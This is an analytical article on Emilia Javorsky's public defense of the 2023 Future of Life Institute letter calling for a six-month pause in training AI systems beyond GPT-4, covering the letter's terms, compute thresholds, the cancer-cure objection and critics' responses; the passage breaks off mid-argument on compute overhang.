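# Emilia Javorsky's public defense of the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training

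## What did the letter ask for, and what was Javorsky's part in it?

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), commonly known as the pause letter, is an open letter in which researchers, executives and other public figures asked AI developers to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The request covered training, the computation in which a developer builds an AI model from data, before anyone uses the model. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, dated the letter 22 March 2023 and released it to the press on 29 March. Emilia Javorsky, a physician-scientist and a director at FLI, signed the letter and was one of three speakers who took reporters' questions on the day of its release.

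Javorsky's background is in medicine and public health. After graduating from medical school in 2014, Javorsky became a research fellow at Massachusetts General Hospital and Harvard Medical School and worked there with Lilit Garibyan on a coolant for removing body fat, according to UMass Medical School's *SOM alum Emilia Javorsky on Forbes '30 Under 30' list* (2017). Javorsky then worked at two companies, Sundaily and Arctic Fox Biomedical, according to the Wyss Institute's *Emilia Javorsky, M.D., M.P.H*. In March 2023 Javorsky was Director of Multistakeholder Engagements at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), according to a press invitation from Mila (2023), the Quebec AI institute. Javorsky later became Director of the Futures Program, which FLI's *Emilia Javorsky MD, MPH* describes as work on futures that realize the benefits of new technology while limiting its risks.

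### The text

The letter came soon after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, according to the survey *One Small Step for Generative AI, One Giant Leap for AGI* (2023). GPT-4 was then the leading frontier model, meaning one at least as capable as any before it. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that GPT-4 scored in around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored in the bottom tenth.

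The letter cited that report as evidence that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". The report only partly supports this claim, because GPT-4 also rated below the fifth percentile on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and OpenAI called the model less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios.

The letter opens with the complaint that AI labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could understand, predict or reliably control. Each lab feels pressure to keep going because its rivals will, a problem usually called race dynamics.

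The letter then lists four risks as questions. Should people let machines flood their information channels with propaganda and untruth? Should they automate away all jobs, including the fulfilling ones? Should they develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart and replace them? Should they risk losing control of their civilization? The first two questions apply to systems much like those already on sale in 2023, while the last two concern the prospect of superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks), which did not exist at the time.

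The writers attached no probability to any of these outcomes. They placed the burden of proof on developers, arguing that powerful systems should be built only once developers are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. The greater the potential effects, the better justified that confidence must be. A reader who thinks superintelligence is far off could still accept this principle and, on that basis, the request for a pause.

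The letter based its timing on *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI's essay on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as AI systems "generally smarter than humans." OpenAI had written that "at some point" independent review before training might become important, and that the most advanced developers might need to agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute" for new models. Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations used in a training run. The letter's response was "We agree. That point is now."

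The quotation is accurate, but OpenAI had promised less than the letter asked for. OpenAI used the word "may," gave no date, and wrote about slowing growth, whereas a ban on anything above GPT-4 would stop it. In the same essay, OpenAI argued for releasing increasingly powerful systems so that society could adapt gradually, and wrote that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. It came closer to the letter in favoring public standards for when a developer should stop a training run, and in wanting major governments to have insight into runs above a certain scale.

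The letter then asks every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, starting at once and for a minimum of six months. The pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors. These conditions address the race between labs, since a lab that paused alone would fall behind, and one that couldn't check whether its rivals had paused would have a reason to keep training in secret. FLI suspected that the labs would welcome a pause and that only competition kept them from pausing.

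The letter did not explain how anyone would verify the pause, as Kahn (2023) pointed out on the day of its release in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a policy brief the Future of Life Institute published two weeks later, proposed that governments monitor the use of compute in data centers and that firmware in AI chips alert regulators to large unauthorized training runs. Both measures depend on new regulation, so neither could have policed a pause that was to begin at once.

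The letter called for governments to impose a moratorium by law or regulation if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. It did not specify how quickly, or which governments should act.

The letter asked labs and independent experts to use the pause to jointly write shared safety protocols for the design and development of advanced AI, with outside experts auditing and overseeing compliance. Systems that followed the protocols were to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", which is the standard of proof in a criminal trial. This is stricter than the OECD AI Principles, which the letter cites as precedent in a footnote and which require that AI systems not pose "unreasonable safety risk". A developer might well show that a risk is reasonable and still leave room for doubt about safety.

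The standard also affects how long the pause would last. The letter sets a minimum of six months, but in its April brief the Future of Life Institute described the request as a pause "until they have protocols in place" that ensure safety to this standard. On that reading, the pause would last longer than six months if the protocols were not in place by then.

Meanwhile developers were to work with policymakers on a longer program of governance:

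- new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarking and provenance systems, to tell real content from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public funding for technical safety research
- institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption, especially to democracy

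FLI conceded within days that this list would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" to finish, but hoped that the pause would help gather the political will.

### What could continue

Two days after the letter's release, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) set out the limits of the request in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The pause would not ban all AI research and development, or the use of systems already on the market. It applied to "a very small pool of actors" able to train systems beyond GPT-4. ChatGPT would have stayed online, a hospital could have kept buying diagnostic software, and a university group could have kept training a small model. FLI warned at the top of the page that its answers did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views, but the letter also says that it is not calling for "a pause on AI development in general".

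The signatories wanted some work on the strongest existing models to go faster. They asked developers to refocus research on making those systems more accurate, safe, interpretable and robust, among other qualities. But making GPT-4 more accurate arguably also makes it more powerful, so whether such work would have broken the pause depends on how one measures power.

### Measuring "more powerful than GPT-4"

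The letter contains no measure of power, another gap that Kahn noticed. The Future of Life Institute later gave two different measures in its FAQ. In one answer, it described the request as covering models "larger than GPT-4", which suggests the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. In another, it called total training computation a good proxy for power and suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold.

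Compute is useful as a measure because a developer can calculate it before a training run begins, and chips and data centers are easier to monitor than ideas. The first difficulty is that OpenAI withheld the figure for GPT-4, along with the model's size, citing competition and safety, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates from the hardware and the duration of the run that GPT-4's training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and marks the estimate as low-precision. It gives the same central estimate, also marked low-precision, for Mistral Large 2, a later French model, so nobody outside the two companies can tell which model used more compute.

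This mattered little in the spring of 2023, because GPT-4 was so far ahead of other models that a rough cutoff would have been good enough for a short pause. According to estimates in FLI's April brief, training GPT-4 had taken about eight times as much compute as training the next closest model.

The harder difficulty is that compute and ability can come apart. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, makes a convenient test case because DeepSeek (2024) published the necessary numbers. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word) that it processes, and its main training run covered 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token:

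6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a sixth of the compute estimated for GPT-4. Under a compute limit set at GPT-4's level, DeepSeek could have trained the model during the pause without anyone's permission.

The answer is less comfortable if the limit is based on test scores. The table compares the models after their main training run but before the tuning that turns a model into a chatbot. It covers six standard tests on which OpenAI and DeepSeek gave the models the same number of worked examples. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is included for contrast, with scores from DeepSeek's tests and a compute figure from Epoch AI.

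| | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (operations) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| MMLU (questions in 57 subjects) | 86.4 | 87.1 | 84.4 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 80.9 | 89.0 | 86.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 67.0 | 65.2 | 54.9 |
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 95.3 | 88.9 | 89.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 96.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
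| WinoGrande (everyday reasoning) | 87.5 | 84.9 | 85.2 |

If regulators had set the limit at GPT-4's score on MMLU, they would have forbidden DeepSeek-V3 despite its modest compute, but a limit at GPT-4's score on HumanEval would have allowed it. Llama 3.1 used nearly twice GPT-4's estimated compute, so it would have exceeded a compute limit set at GPT-4's level, yet it scored below GPT-4 on five of the six tests. The two companies ran the tests separately, so small gaps in the table, such as DeepSeek-V3's 0.7-point lead on MMLU, deserve little weight. The eight-point gap on DROP is harder to attribute to differences in testing procedure.

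Another practical drawback of scores is that they require a model to test, while the letter asked labs to refrain from training in the first place. Forecasting scores before training could reduce this problem. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pass rate on part of HumanEval from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, but it also reported that some abilities remained hard to predict.

A model's score can also rise after most of the computing is done. In DeepSeek's tests, the finished chat version of Llama 3.1 scored 88.6 on MMLU, above GPT-4, although DeepSeek posed the questions differently to this version than to the earlier one. For DeepSeek-V3, the final tuning took 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours used in the full training. A limit on scores might forbid such tuning, whereas a limit on compute would allow it, in keeping with the letter's call for better versions of existing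 systems.

Reading the letter as a limit on compute is therefore more workable, at least for a period of months. Over years, a fixed limit lets through increasingly strong models because, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) warns, better algorithms steadily lower the compute needed for a given ability. Hardware capacity has also grown. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated a monthly capacity for a single site that is equivalent to one GPT-4-scale training run every day and a half.

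### The signatures

On the morning of 29 March 2023, the letter had more than 1,100 signatures, by Kahn's count. Two days later, Akhil (2023) reported over 30,000 in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*. The institute's next figures were lower, at "over 20,000" in the policy brief of 12 April and 27,565 on 5 May. It had meanwhile tightened its checks after pranksters added false names, which may explain the drop. In August 2026, the institute showed more than 31,000 on the letter's page.

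Most of the signatories did not help write the letter. According to the FAQ, FLI staff wrote it in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits, and the other signatories first saw it when FLI asked them to sign. The FAQ doesn't name the staff members, so it doesn't show which sentences, if any, Javorsky wrote. Javorsky appears in the list of prominent signatories as "Physician-Scientist & Director, Future of Life Institute", just above Mark Brakel, FLI's director of policy. Because Javorsky worked for the letter's publisher, this signature carries less weight as an independent endorsement than those of outside scientists such as Russell.

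## How has Javorsky explained and defended the letter?

### The press conference

Javorsky defended the letter on the day of its release in an online session for reporters that Mila had scheduled. The other speakers were Max Tegmark, FLI's president and a physics professor at MIT, and Yoshua Bengio, Mila's founder and scientific director.

Only two remarks by Javorsky have turned up in press coverage of the session, both in BetaKit's *A|I*, a Canadian technology newsletter that did not print the reporters' questions. She said AI development was "outpacing our ability to make sense of it, know what risks it poses" and reduce those risks. She also said a six-month pause would give people time to understand AI better and "create governance around it," and that it "buys us time for those conversations, risk analyses and risk mitigation efforts."

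Javorsky argues that AI is advancing faster than people can understand or govern it, and that a pause would let them catch up. In the quoted remarks, Javorsky doesn't say what harm would follow if people failed to catch up, although the letter lists four possible harms, or what would happen after the pause. If labs resumed training at the old speed, the gap would start to widen again, so the benefit would last only if new rules slowed or steered later training runs. The governance Javorsky mentions could include such rules, but the quoted remarks don't specify them.

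Javorsky also gave no reason for choosing six months over three or twelve. According to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), Bengio told the same reporters that six months was "not going to be enough for society to find all the solutions" and called the pause a place to start. Javorsky's first phrase, about time to create governance, sounds more confident than that, but her second, about buying time for conversations, is compatible with Bengio's view.

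No statement by Javorsky on enforcement has been found. Neither remark mentions the government moratorium that the letter proposed as a fallback, or how anyone would check compliance. No other interview or panel from 2023 or 2024 in which Javorsky discussed the letter has been found.

### Hopeful futures and concentrated power

Javorsky's later appearances deal more with what AI should be for. In the Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Podcast*, an undated series that collects hopeful scenarios for the future, Javorsky looked forward to AI that improves health and advances bioengineering and space exploration. According to the podcast's summary, Javorsky cared about both the speed of AI's progress and how well it fits human goals, and wanted regulation that involves many groups and goes beyond theory. These views are consistent with the letter's limited request.

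The Future of Life Institute's *Emilia Javorsky on how AI Concentrates Power*, another undated podcast, discusses a danger that the two press conference remarks don't mention. FLI was inviting grant applications for work on preventing AI from concentrating power, and the conversation also covered open-source AI, institutions and the prospect of a global monoculture. A pause in training alone would do little to prevent the concentration of power. In 2023 it would have left OpenAI with the strongest model for as long as the pause lasted. The letter also called for regulators and public oversight, which are more relevant to this problem.

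*Emilia Javorsky on the Risks and Opportunities of AI*, a Future of Life Institute video from 27 October 2025, again pairs hope with danger in its title.

### Does slowing AI delay cures?

Javorsky has answered one objection at length, that slowing AI would cause deaths by delaying cures. Tristan Harris raised it in spring 2026 while interviewing Javorsky on the podcast of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the technology industry. Harris, who called Javorsky a friend and an ally, rejects the argument himself. In his description, if superintelligence can cure cancer, anyone who wants to slow it down is "essentially letting people die."

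Rough arithmetic shows why the objection has force. According to Harris, cancer kills almost 10 million people a year. If superintelligence produced a complete cure, every patient received it at once, and a six-month pause in training delayed it by six months, about five million more people would die because of the pause. Anyone defending a pause has to reject one of these assumptions or show that the pause would prevent something worse.

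In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer*, Javorsky (2026) argues that biology's complexity, poor data and misaligned incentives hold back new cancer treatments more than a shortage of intelligence does. Javorsky is disputing a 2024 forecast by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. The essay appeared on 16 March 2026, three years after the letter, and concerns the race to superintelligence, so it supports a six-month pause only indirectly. The Future of Life Institute covered the same obstacles in a podcast released four days later, *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer (with Emilia Javorsky)* (2026).

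The essay grew out of the death of Javorsky's father from esophageal cancer. A survival table that Javorsky consulted after the diagnosis showed that 20% of patients lived for five years. Fourteen years later, the figure was 21.9%. Javorsky cites this as evidence that medicine has stalled, but such slow progress is also why many people hope AI will speed medicine up.

#### Has medicine already had its intelligence explosion?

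Javorsky argues that more intelligence would not be enough, because medicine has already had plenty of it. Medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and, by some estimates, only 73 days by 2020, yet the number of new drugs approved each year has barely grown.

The 73-day figure is weak. In a correction to the interview, the Center for Humane Technology traced it to a 2011 paper that gives no method for it, and a figure for 2020 published in 2011 could only have been a forecast. Doubling every 73 days would mean growing 32-fold in a year, which can hardly be true of what doctors understand about disease. The flat approvals still need explaining, and they suggest that something other than a lack of research holds medicine back. But an advocate of superintelligence could answer that having more papers than anyone can read is the problem a more capable AI would solve.

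#### Complexity and data

Javorsky accepts that AI can greatly speed up mathematics and physics, where the rules are known. Biology has no complete set of rules, and cancer is especially hard because it involves the immune system and the blood supply, and varies between patients and even within a single tumor. Javorsky told Harris that simulating one minute of a person's biology would be infeasible even with the whole Earth covered in GPUs, the chips used to train AI.

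That is a good argument against simulating the body from physics, but AI may not need such a simulation. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, and Javorsky herself says it succeeded because it learned from a database of sequences and structures that scientists had spent decades recording. With enough good data, AI could do without a full set of rules.

The case therefore depends more on data, where it is stronger. AI is good at finding breast cancer in mammograms because radiologists have labeled large numbers of images. Javorsky says the United States has no comparable national collection of cancer genetics and scans in compatible formats. She would like to see more projects like UK Biobank, which has followed 500,000 people for years and measured thousands of features of their bodies. IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Really Need Smarter AI to Cure Cancer?* (2026),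 which introduces an interview with Javorsky about the essay, points out that AI cannot analyze patient data that nobody collected. A superintelligence might work out which measurements would be most useful, but people would still have to provide the samples and wait for the results.

#### Trials and patients

Clinical trials add a further delay. Javorsky told Harris that cancer trials mostly need to follow patients for five or six years, whereas people exposed to COVID-19 show symptoms within 7 to 10 days. This is a reason to doubt that AI could compress a century of medicine into a decade, but long trials do not reduce the delay a pause would cause. If a pause moved a drug's discovery from January to July 2030, a six-year trial would make it available in July 2036 instead of January 2036.

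Javorsky's point about the number of patients is more useful against the objection. AI is already producing new molecules quickly, but nobody can increase the number of trial participants or tumor samples to match. If promising drugs are already waiting for trials, a short gap in new ones may do patients little harm.

Better AI could still help by choosing which drugs go to trial. Javorsky says more than 90% of treatments that work in mice fail in humans. If a more capable system raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, the same number of trials would yield twice as many working drugs. Javorsky also expects AI to get better at predicting which drugs will work, but she thinks the improvement will come from specialized tools and better human data.

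#### Incentives and money

Even a drug that works may never reach patients, and Javorsky gives antibiotics as an example. Doctors use new ones sparingly to keep bacteria from becoming resistant, so companies earn little from them and some promising candidates never complete the approval process. American hospitals earn more by providing more care, whether or not it makes patients healthier. In *AI vs Cancer summary*, Javorsky describes healthcare as a coordination failure in which everyone can see the system collapsing and no one can escape. The letter described the race between AI labs in similar terms.

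These examples show that a cure takes more than a scientific discovery. They are weaker evidence that AI discoveries have no value, since a highly effective cancer drug would probably attract far more money than an antibiotic kept in reserve.

Javorsky also argues that the race to superintelligence may itself be delaying cures, because it absorbs money that medicine could use. The essay compares the US National Cancer Institute's 2025 budget of $7.2 billion with a projected $540 billion of private spending on superintelligence in 2026. The institute's budget is 1.3% of that projected spending. But the comparison leaves out drug companies, charities and other countries, so it understates what the world spends on cancer research.

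It is also unclear how much of the AI money would otherwise have gone to medicine. The essay reports that biotech's share of funding is at a 20-year low, but a share can fall just because AI investment is growing. In the interview with Harris, Javorsky said venture funding for new biotech ideas was at a 10-year low. If so, that funding has fallen in absolute terms, though not necessarily because of AI. The money saved by a pause in training would have gone to cancer research only if investors or governments had chosen to spend it there.

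### The case for large medical gains

Amodei's forecast is the most ambitious on the opposing side, but others also expect major gains. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, had predicted that two new AI supercomputers could help turn most cancers into manageable conditions within five to eight years. Trey Ideker, who leads a government-funded program in precision oncology, thought AI and big data could "absolutely" make a massive dent in cancer within eight years, but that AI alone would not solve it. Ideker's view is perhaps the most awkward for both sides, because it is consistent with Javorsky's claim that intelligence is not enough but still implies that slower progress in AI could lead to more deaths.

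The companies' promises have been less precise. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in September 2025 that "maybe" AI could find a cure for cancer with 10 gigawatts of computing power. According to Transformer, Amodei conceded in 2026 that the claim that AI will cure cancer had become "more a cliche than it is inspiring", and that AI companies had yet to deliver on their big promises. He could concede this without giving up the forecast, because it concerns only results so far.

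Javorsky's essay calls the promise "largely unexamined", but Thomas (2024) had criticized it two years earlier in *"AI will cure cancer" misunderstands both AI and medicine*, after watching a televised debate in which skeptics and enthusiasts about AI safety agreed on little except that promise. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus welcomed the essay's attack on the belief that technology alone can solve such problems, though in *F Cancer* he did not agree with all of the essay. Javorsky went too far in telling Harris that medicine had yet to cure any complex chronic disease. The podcast's corrections give hepatitis C and some types of leukemia as counterexamples.

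Javorsky and Amodei disagree about whether more general intelligence would ease the other constraints on medicine. Javorsky already expects AI to predict which drugs are toxic, find early signs that a treatment is working, cut paperwork and lower the cost of CAR T therapy, a treatment made from a patient's own cells that can cost more than $400,000. Several of these uses address bottlenecks that the essay describes. Amodei's side can argue that a more capable general system would do all of this better, or build better tools for it.

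Javorsky answers that specialized tools can deliver the benefits without the dangers of superintelligence, so the public faces a "false choice" between curing cancer and avoiding risks such as mass unemployment and extinction. The letter made a similar distinction, since its proposed pause did not cover medical software or small models. But this distinction is hard to maintain if general-purpose models become useful in biology, because a pause in training them would then slow medical research too.

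By the earlier arithmetic, if only a tenth of a six-month delay in AI carried through to a cancer cure, about 500,000 more people would die. So showing that intelligence is a minor bottleneck is not enough to justify a pause. Javorsky acknowledged to Harris that comparing two routes to a cure covers only the benefits, and that a full analysis must also weigh the risks. A defender of the pause would have to show that it reduces those risks enough to outweigh the harm from any delay it causes.

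## What did critics object to, and how were they answered?

Javorsky's only known detailed reply to a critic addresses the objection that a pause would delay cures. Other critics attacked the letter within hours of its release, and most replies came from FLI's FAQ, Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio.

### Hype and present harms

Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work the letter cites. The letter's first footnote begins with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. On 31 March 2023 the four issued a statement, which Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes at length. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed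 those recommendations.

*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, argues that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes people see a mind where there is only a program, and draws attention away from the companies that build it. It attributes the harms to "the acts of people and corporations" and asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, suspected that the letter would benefit the companies it sought to regulate, Kahn reported. He expected the real damage to come from ordinary mistakes by models that companies were connecting to the internet.

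In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Tegmark answered the complaint about citations by saying that citing someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence." But the four authors don't endorse the sentence that cites them, which says that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity". They called such systems imaginary, and the harms in their paper don't depend on such systems. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whom the letter also cites, objected that AI can worsen dangers such as nuclear war without reaching human-level intelligence. Another cited researcher, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, stood by the letter.

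The Future of Life Institute answered the wider charge by saying that it took present harms seriously and had supported the EU's AI Act and a US framework for managing AI risk. It admitted that it might be wrong about how soon AI would match people at almost any task, but argued that the consequences would be profound if it was right. It also pointed to dangers that did not depend on that forecast. In 2022, for instance, researchers showed that a model built to design drugs could design biochemical weapons instead.

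That answers critics who thought FLI was indifferent to present harms. It is a weaker answer to those who objected to what the letter asked for, since a pause in training would have left every existing product on sale with its faults. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian told Tech Policy Press, in *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems*, that he would have favored a pause that included deployed systems and came with a plan for what would follow. Although they did not make the headlines, the letter's requests for auditing and liability do bear on existing products.

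The charge of hype has weakened since 2023 because later models can do far more of the general tasks the letter referred to, but the complaint about products already in use is as strong as it was then.

### Two labs and no referee

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, doubted that companies could arrange a pause among themselves. When the hosts of the Hard Fork podcast asked why he couldn't just email his engineers and tell them to stop, he answered, "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023) reports that he saw no effective way to pause without governments. Bill Gates, who didn't sign the letter, likewise said that asking one group to pause would not solve the problem.

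An example with two labs shows why Pichai's question is hard to answer. Suppose each lab can pause or keep training. The numbers below measure how much each lab likes the result, with Lab A's score first.

| | Lab B pauses | Lab B trains |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Lab A trains | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If lab B pauses, lab A gets 4 by training and 3 by pausing. If B trains, A gets 1 by training and 0 by pausing. So A trains whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Both end up with 1, although both would get 3 by pausing together. A government could change this by imposing a 2-point penalty on any lab that trains. Training would then be worth 2 if the other lab paused and −1 if it trained, so each lab would do better to pause in either case.

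The Future of Life Institute believed that the labs would like a pause and that a public commitment by all of them would ease the pressure to compete. In the table, however, the labs train even though they would like a pause. A promise is enough only if each lab prefers a joint pause to winning alone, for instance if winning alone were worth 2 instead of 4. A lab that trusted its rival's promise would then have no reason to break its own.

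The labs of 2023 are unlikely to have valued winning so little. *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* noted that Microsoft had put $10 billion into OpenAI. That September, Tegmark himself told The Guardian (2023) that executives had kept going because they were in a "race to the bottom".

The letter had a fallback for this problem, a government moratorium, which Pichai's objection partly supports. He wanted regulation but didn't endorse a moratorium. Andrew Ng, a deep learning pioneer who was then chief executive of Landing AI, rejected the fallback. According to Kahn, Ng agreed that only governments could enforce a pause, but thought that having them stop "emerging technologies they don't understand" would be anti-competitive and set a terrible precedent. He pointed to people AI was already helping in education, health care and food.

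The closest thing to a reply is FLI's comparison with the 1975 Asilomar conference. Scientists had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and at the conference they agreed on rules for resuming the research safely. Biotechnology then made huge progress, which counts against Ng's view that a pause must be bad for innovation. The precedent is weaker evidence that an AI pause could be enforced, because the scientists at Asilomar were mostly academics with much less money at stake than Google or Microsoft.

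In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio admitted that there was little hope of persuading the companies. He suspected that many people inside them wanted regulation, because less cautious companies had held an advantage since ChatGPT's release. Other signatories also had doubts. Murray quotes Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist at UC Irvine who signed on the first day but wasn't sure that anyone could implement a real pause. None of this produced a way to enforce the pause in the spring of 2023, when it was supposed to begin.

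### Would rivals catch up?

A pause would help any developer that ignored it. Scott Alexander sets out this objection in *Pause For Thought*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. If the United States paused and China didn't, the United States would be in the same position as before, but with a smaller lead. The same problem arises between companies, because those that care most about safety are the most likely to comply.

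One of the Future of Life Institute's two answers was that nobody "wins" by developing a powerful system that may be uncontrollable. This argument persuades only people who already think the next models would be that dangerous. Companies have since sold many models stronger than GPT-4, so there was something to win by building models at that level.

FLI's other answer, that six months is too short for anyone to catch up, holds up better in China's case. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that came close to GPT-4 on several standard tests, appeared 21 months after GPT-4. Other Chinese models may have reached that level earlier, so the lead may have been shorter, but it was probably well over six months. A six-month pause would have cut a 21-month lead to 15 months.

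But the answer only works for a short pause. Two more pauses of the same length would have reduced the lead to 3 months, and a fourth would have used it up. FLI's policy brief described a pause that would last until safety protocols were in place, which could have taken long enough to use up the lead, especially if FLI insisted on a strict safety standard.

Spinellis raised another objection in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, complaining that a limit set at GPT-4's level would hold back OpenAI while others, many of them companies with ties to the signatories, improved their own models. This describes the rule correctly, since any lab below the limit could keep training until it reached GPT-4's level. Tegmark told Reuters that the letter was "not about one company", which addresses its purpose but not its effect.

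### Technical detail and the GPT-5 mistake

An early version of the letter asked labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, "including the currently-being-trained GPT-5". *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* first quoted that wording, then corrected its text to match the final letter, which omits the phrase. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company was not training GPT-5.

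Sam Altman brought the mistake up again on 13 April, at an event at MIT. He said the claim made the letter "sort of silly", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says There's No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet*. FLI had already removed the claim. Altman also criticized the letter more generally for "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023) reported.

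Altman said the letter had left out things OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4 that raised "all sorts of safety issues". The company had just announced plugins, which let the model browse the web, run code and take actions for a user. Plugins can make a model more dangerous without a new training run, so the pause would not have covered them. Narayanan had also worried about plugins, though he and Altman agreed on little else about the letter.

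*OpenAI CEO says era of giant AI models is over* (Musto, 2023) reports that at the same event Altman predicted the end of the era of "giant, giant models" and said OpenAI would improve its models in other ways. If he is right, total training compute, the measure of power FLI suggested in its FAQ, would miss some of the progress it was meant to capture. The FAQ does not address plugins.

OpenAI could apparently have agreed to the letter's minimum six-month pause without delaying GPT-5. On 16 May, Altman told the US Senate that the company had no plans to start training GPT-5 within six months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). That period ran to mid-November, whereas a six-month pause starting on the day of the letter's release would have ended in late September. A pause might have affected Google more, since The Decoder expected its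 Gemini system later that year.

In May Altman signed a 22-word statement from the Center for AI Safety that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) remarked that it hardly contained more nuance than the pause letter. The comparison is a little unfair to Altman. A request to stop needs enough technical detail to make clear what must stop, and the statement he signed didn't ask anyone to stop anything.

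### Too short

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superintelligence since the early 2000s, refused to sign because he thought the letter's proposal was too weak. Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, expressed respect for those who signed and said that a six-month pause would be "better than no moratorium". But he expected the real danger to come once AI surpassed human intelligence, and he saw no sign that researchers would soon be ready for it. He wanted governments to halt large training runs worldwide and indefinitely, and to enforce the halt by bombing a rogue data center if necessary.

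Bengio had conceded at the press conference that six months would not be enough to find all the solutions. He called the letter "just the beginning", according to Mila, and said more ambitious and better thought-out proposals would have to follow. He later defended the modest request by comparing it to climate policy, where every step in the right direction helps even if it falls far short.

The comparison with cutting carbon emissions only partly works. A ton of carbon dioxide that nobody emits is a lasting gain, even if emissions later return to their old level. A pause that ends without new rules only delays the same events by six months. Javorsky's remark that a pause "buys us time" has the same weakness. The Future of Life Institute's only answer was its hope, a reasonable one, that the pause would help channel political will into longer-lasting measures.

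Yudkowsky and Bengio also differed on how to talk to the public. Bengio wanted to start a discussion, and a limited request could attract people who would never sign a call for a permanent halt. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky argued that people hearing about the danger for the first time deserved to know what it would take to prevent it. In his view, a modest request misleads people about the size of the problem.

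Some later proposals come closer to Yudkowsky's timescale, though not to his demand. In July 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen recommended a deal between the major world powers to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

### Could a pause backfire?

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI, hosted a debate on pausing. According to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, many participants had signed the letter, but the organizers could find nobody to defend a simple six-month pause. Alexander calls the letter a watered-down compromise that people signed to show support for one of the stronger positions behind it.

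One reason was that most participants thought companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big model anyway, which fits what Altman told the Senate. The more serious worry was a "compute overhang". During a pause, chips would still get cheaper and researchers would still find better methods. Labs could then use all those improvements at once when the pause ended, so AI would advance in one jump. Gradual progress is arguably safer, because it lets developers find faults in each model before they build a much stronger one.

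Nora Belrose, an AI researcher then at EleutherAI, pressed this argument in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. Belrose assumed that the computing power a given sum can buy doubles every 2.5 years. After a pause of *t* years, the same budget would therefore buy 2^(*t*/2.5) times as much. Over ten years that makes 16 times as much, which would be a large jump indeed. For the pause that the letter requested, the figure is much smaller:

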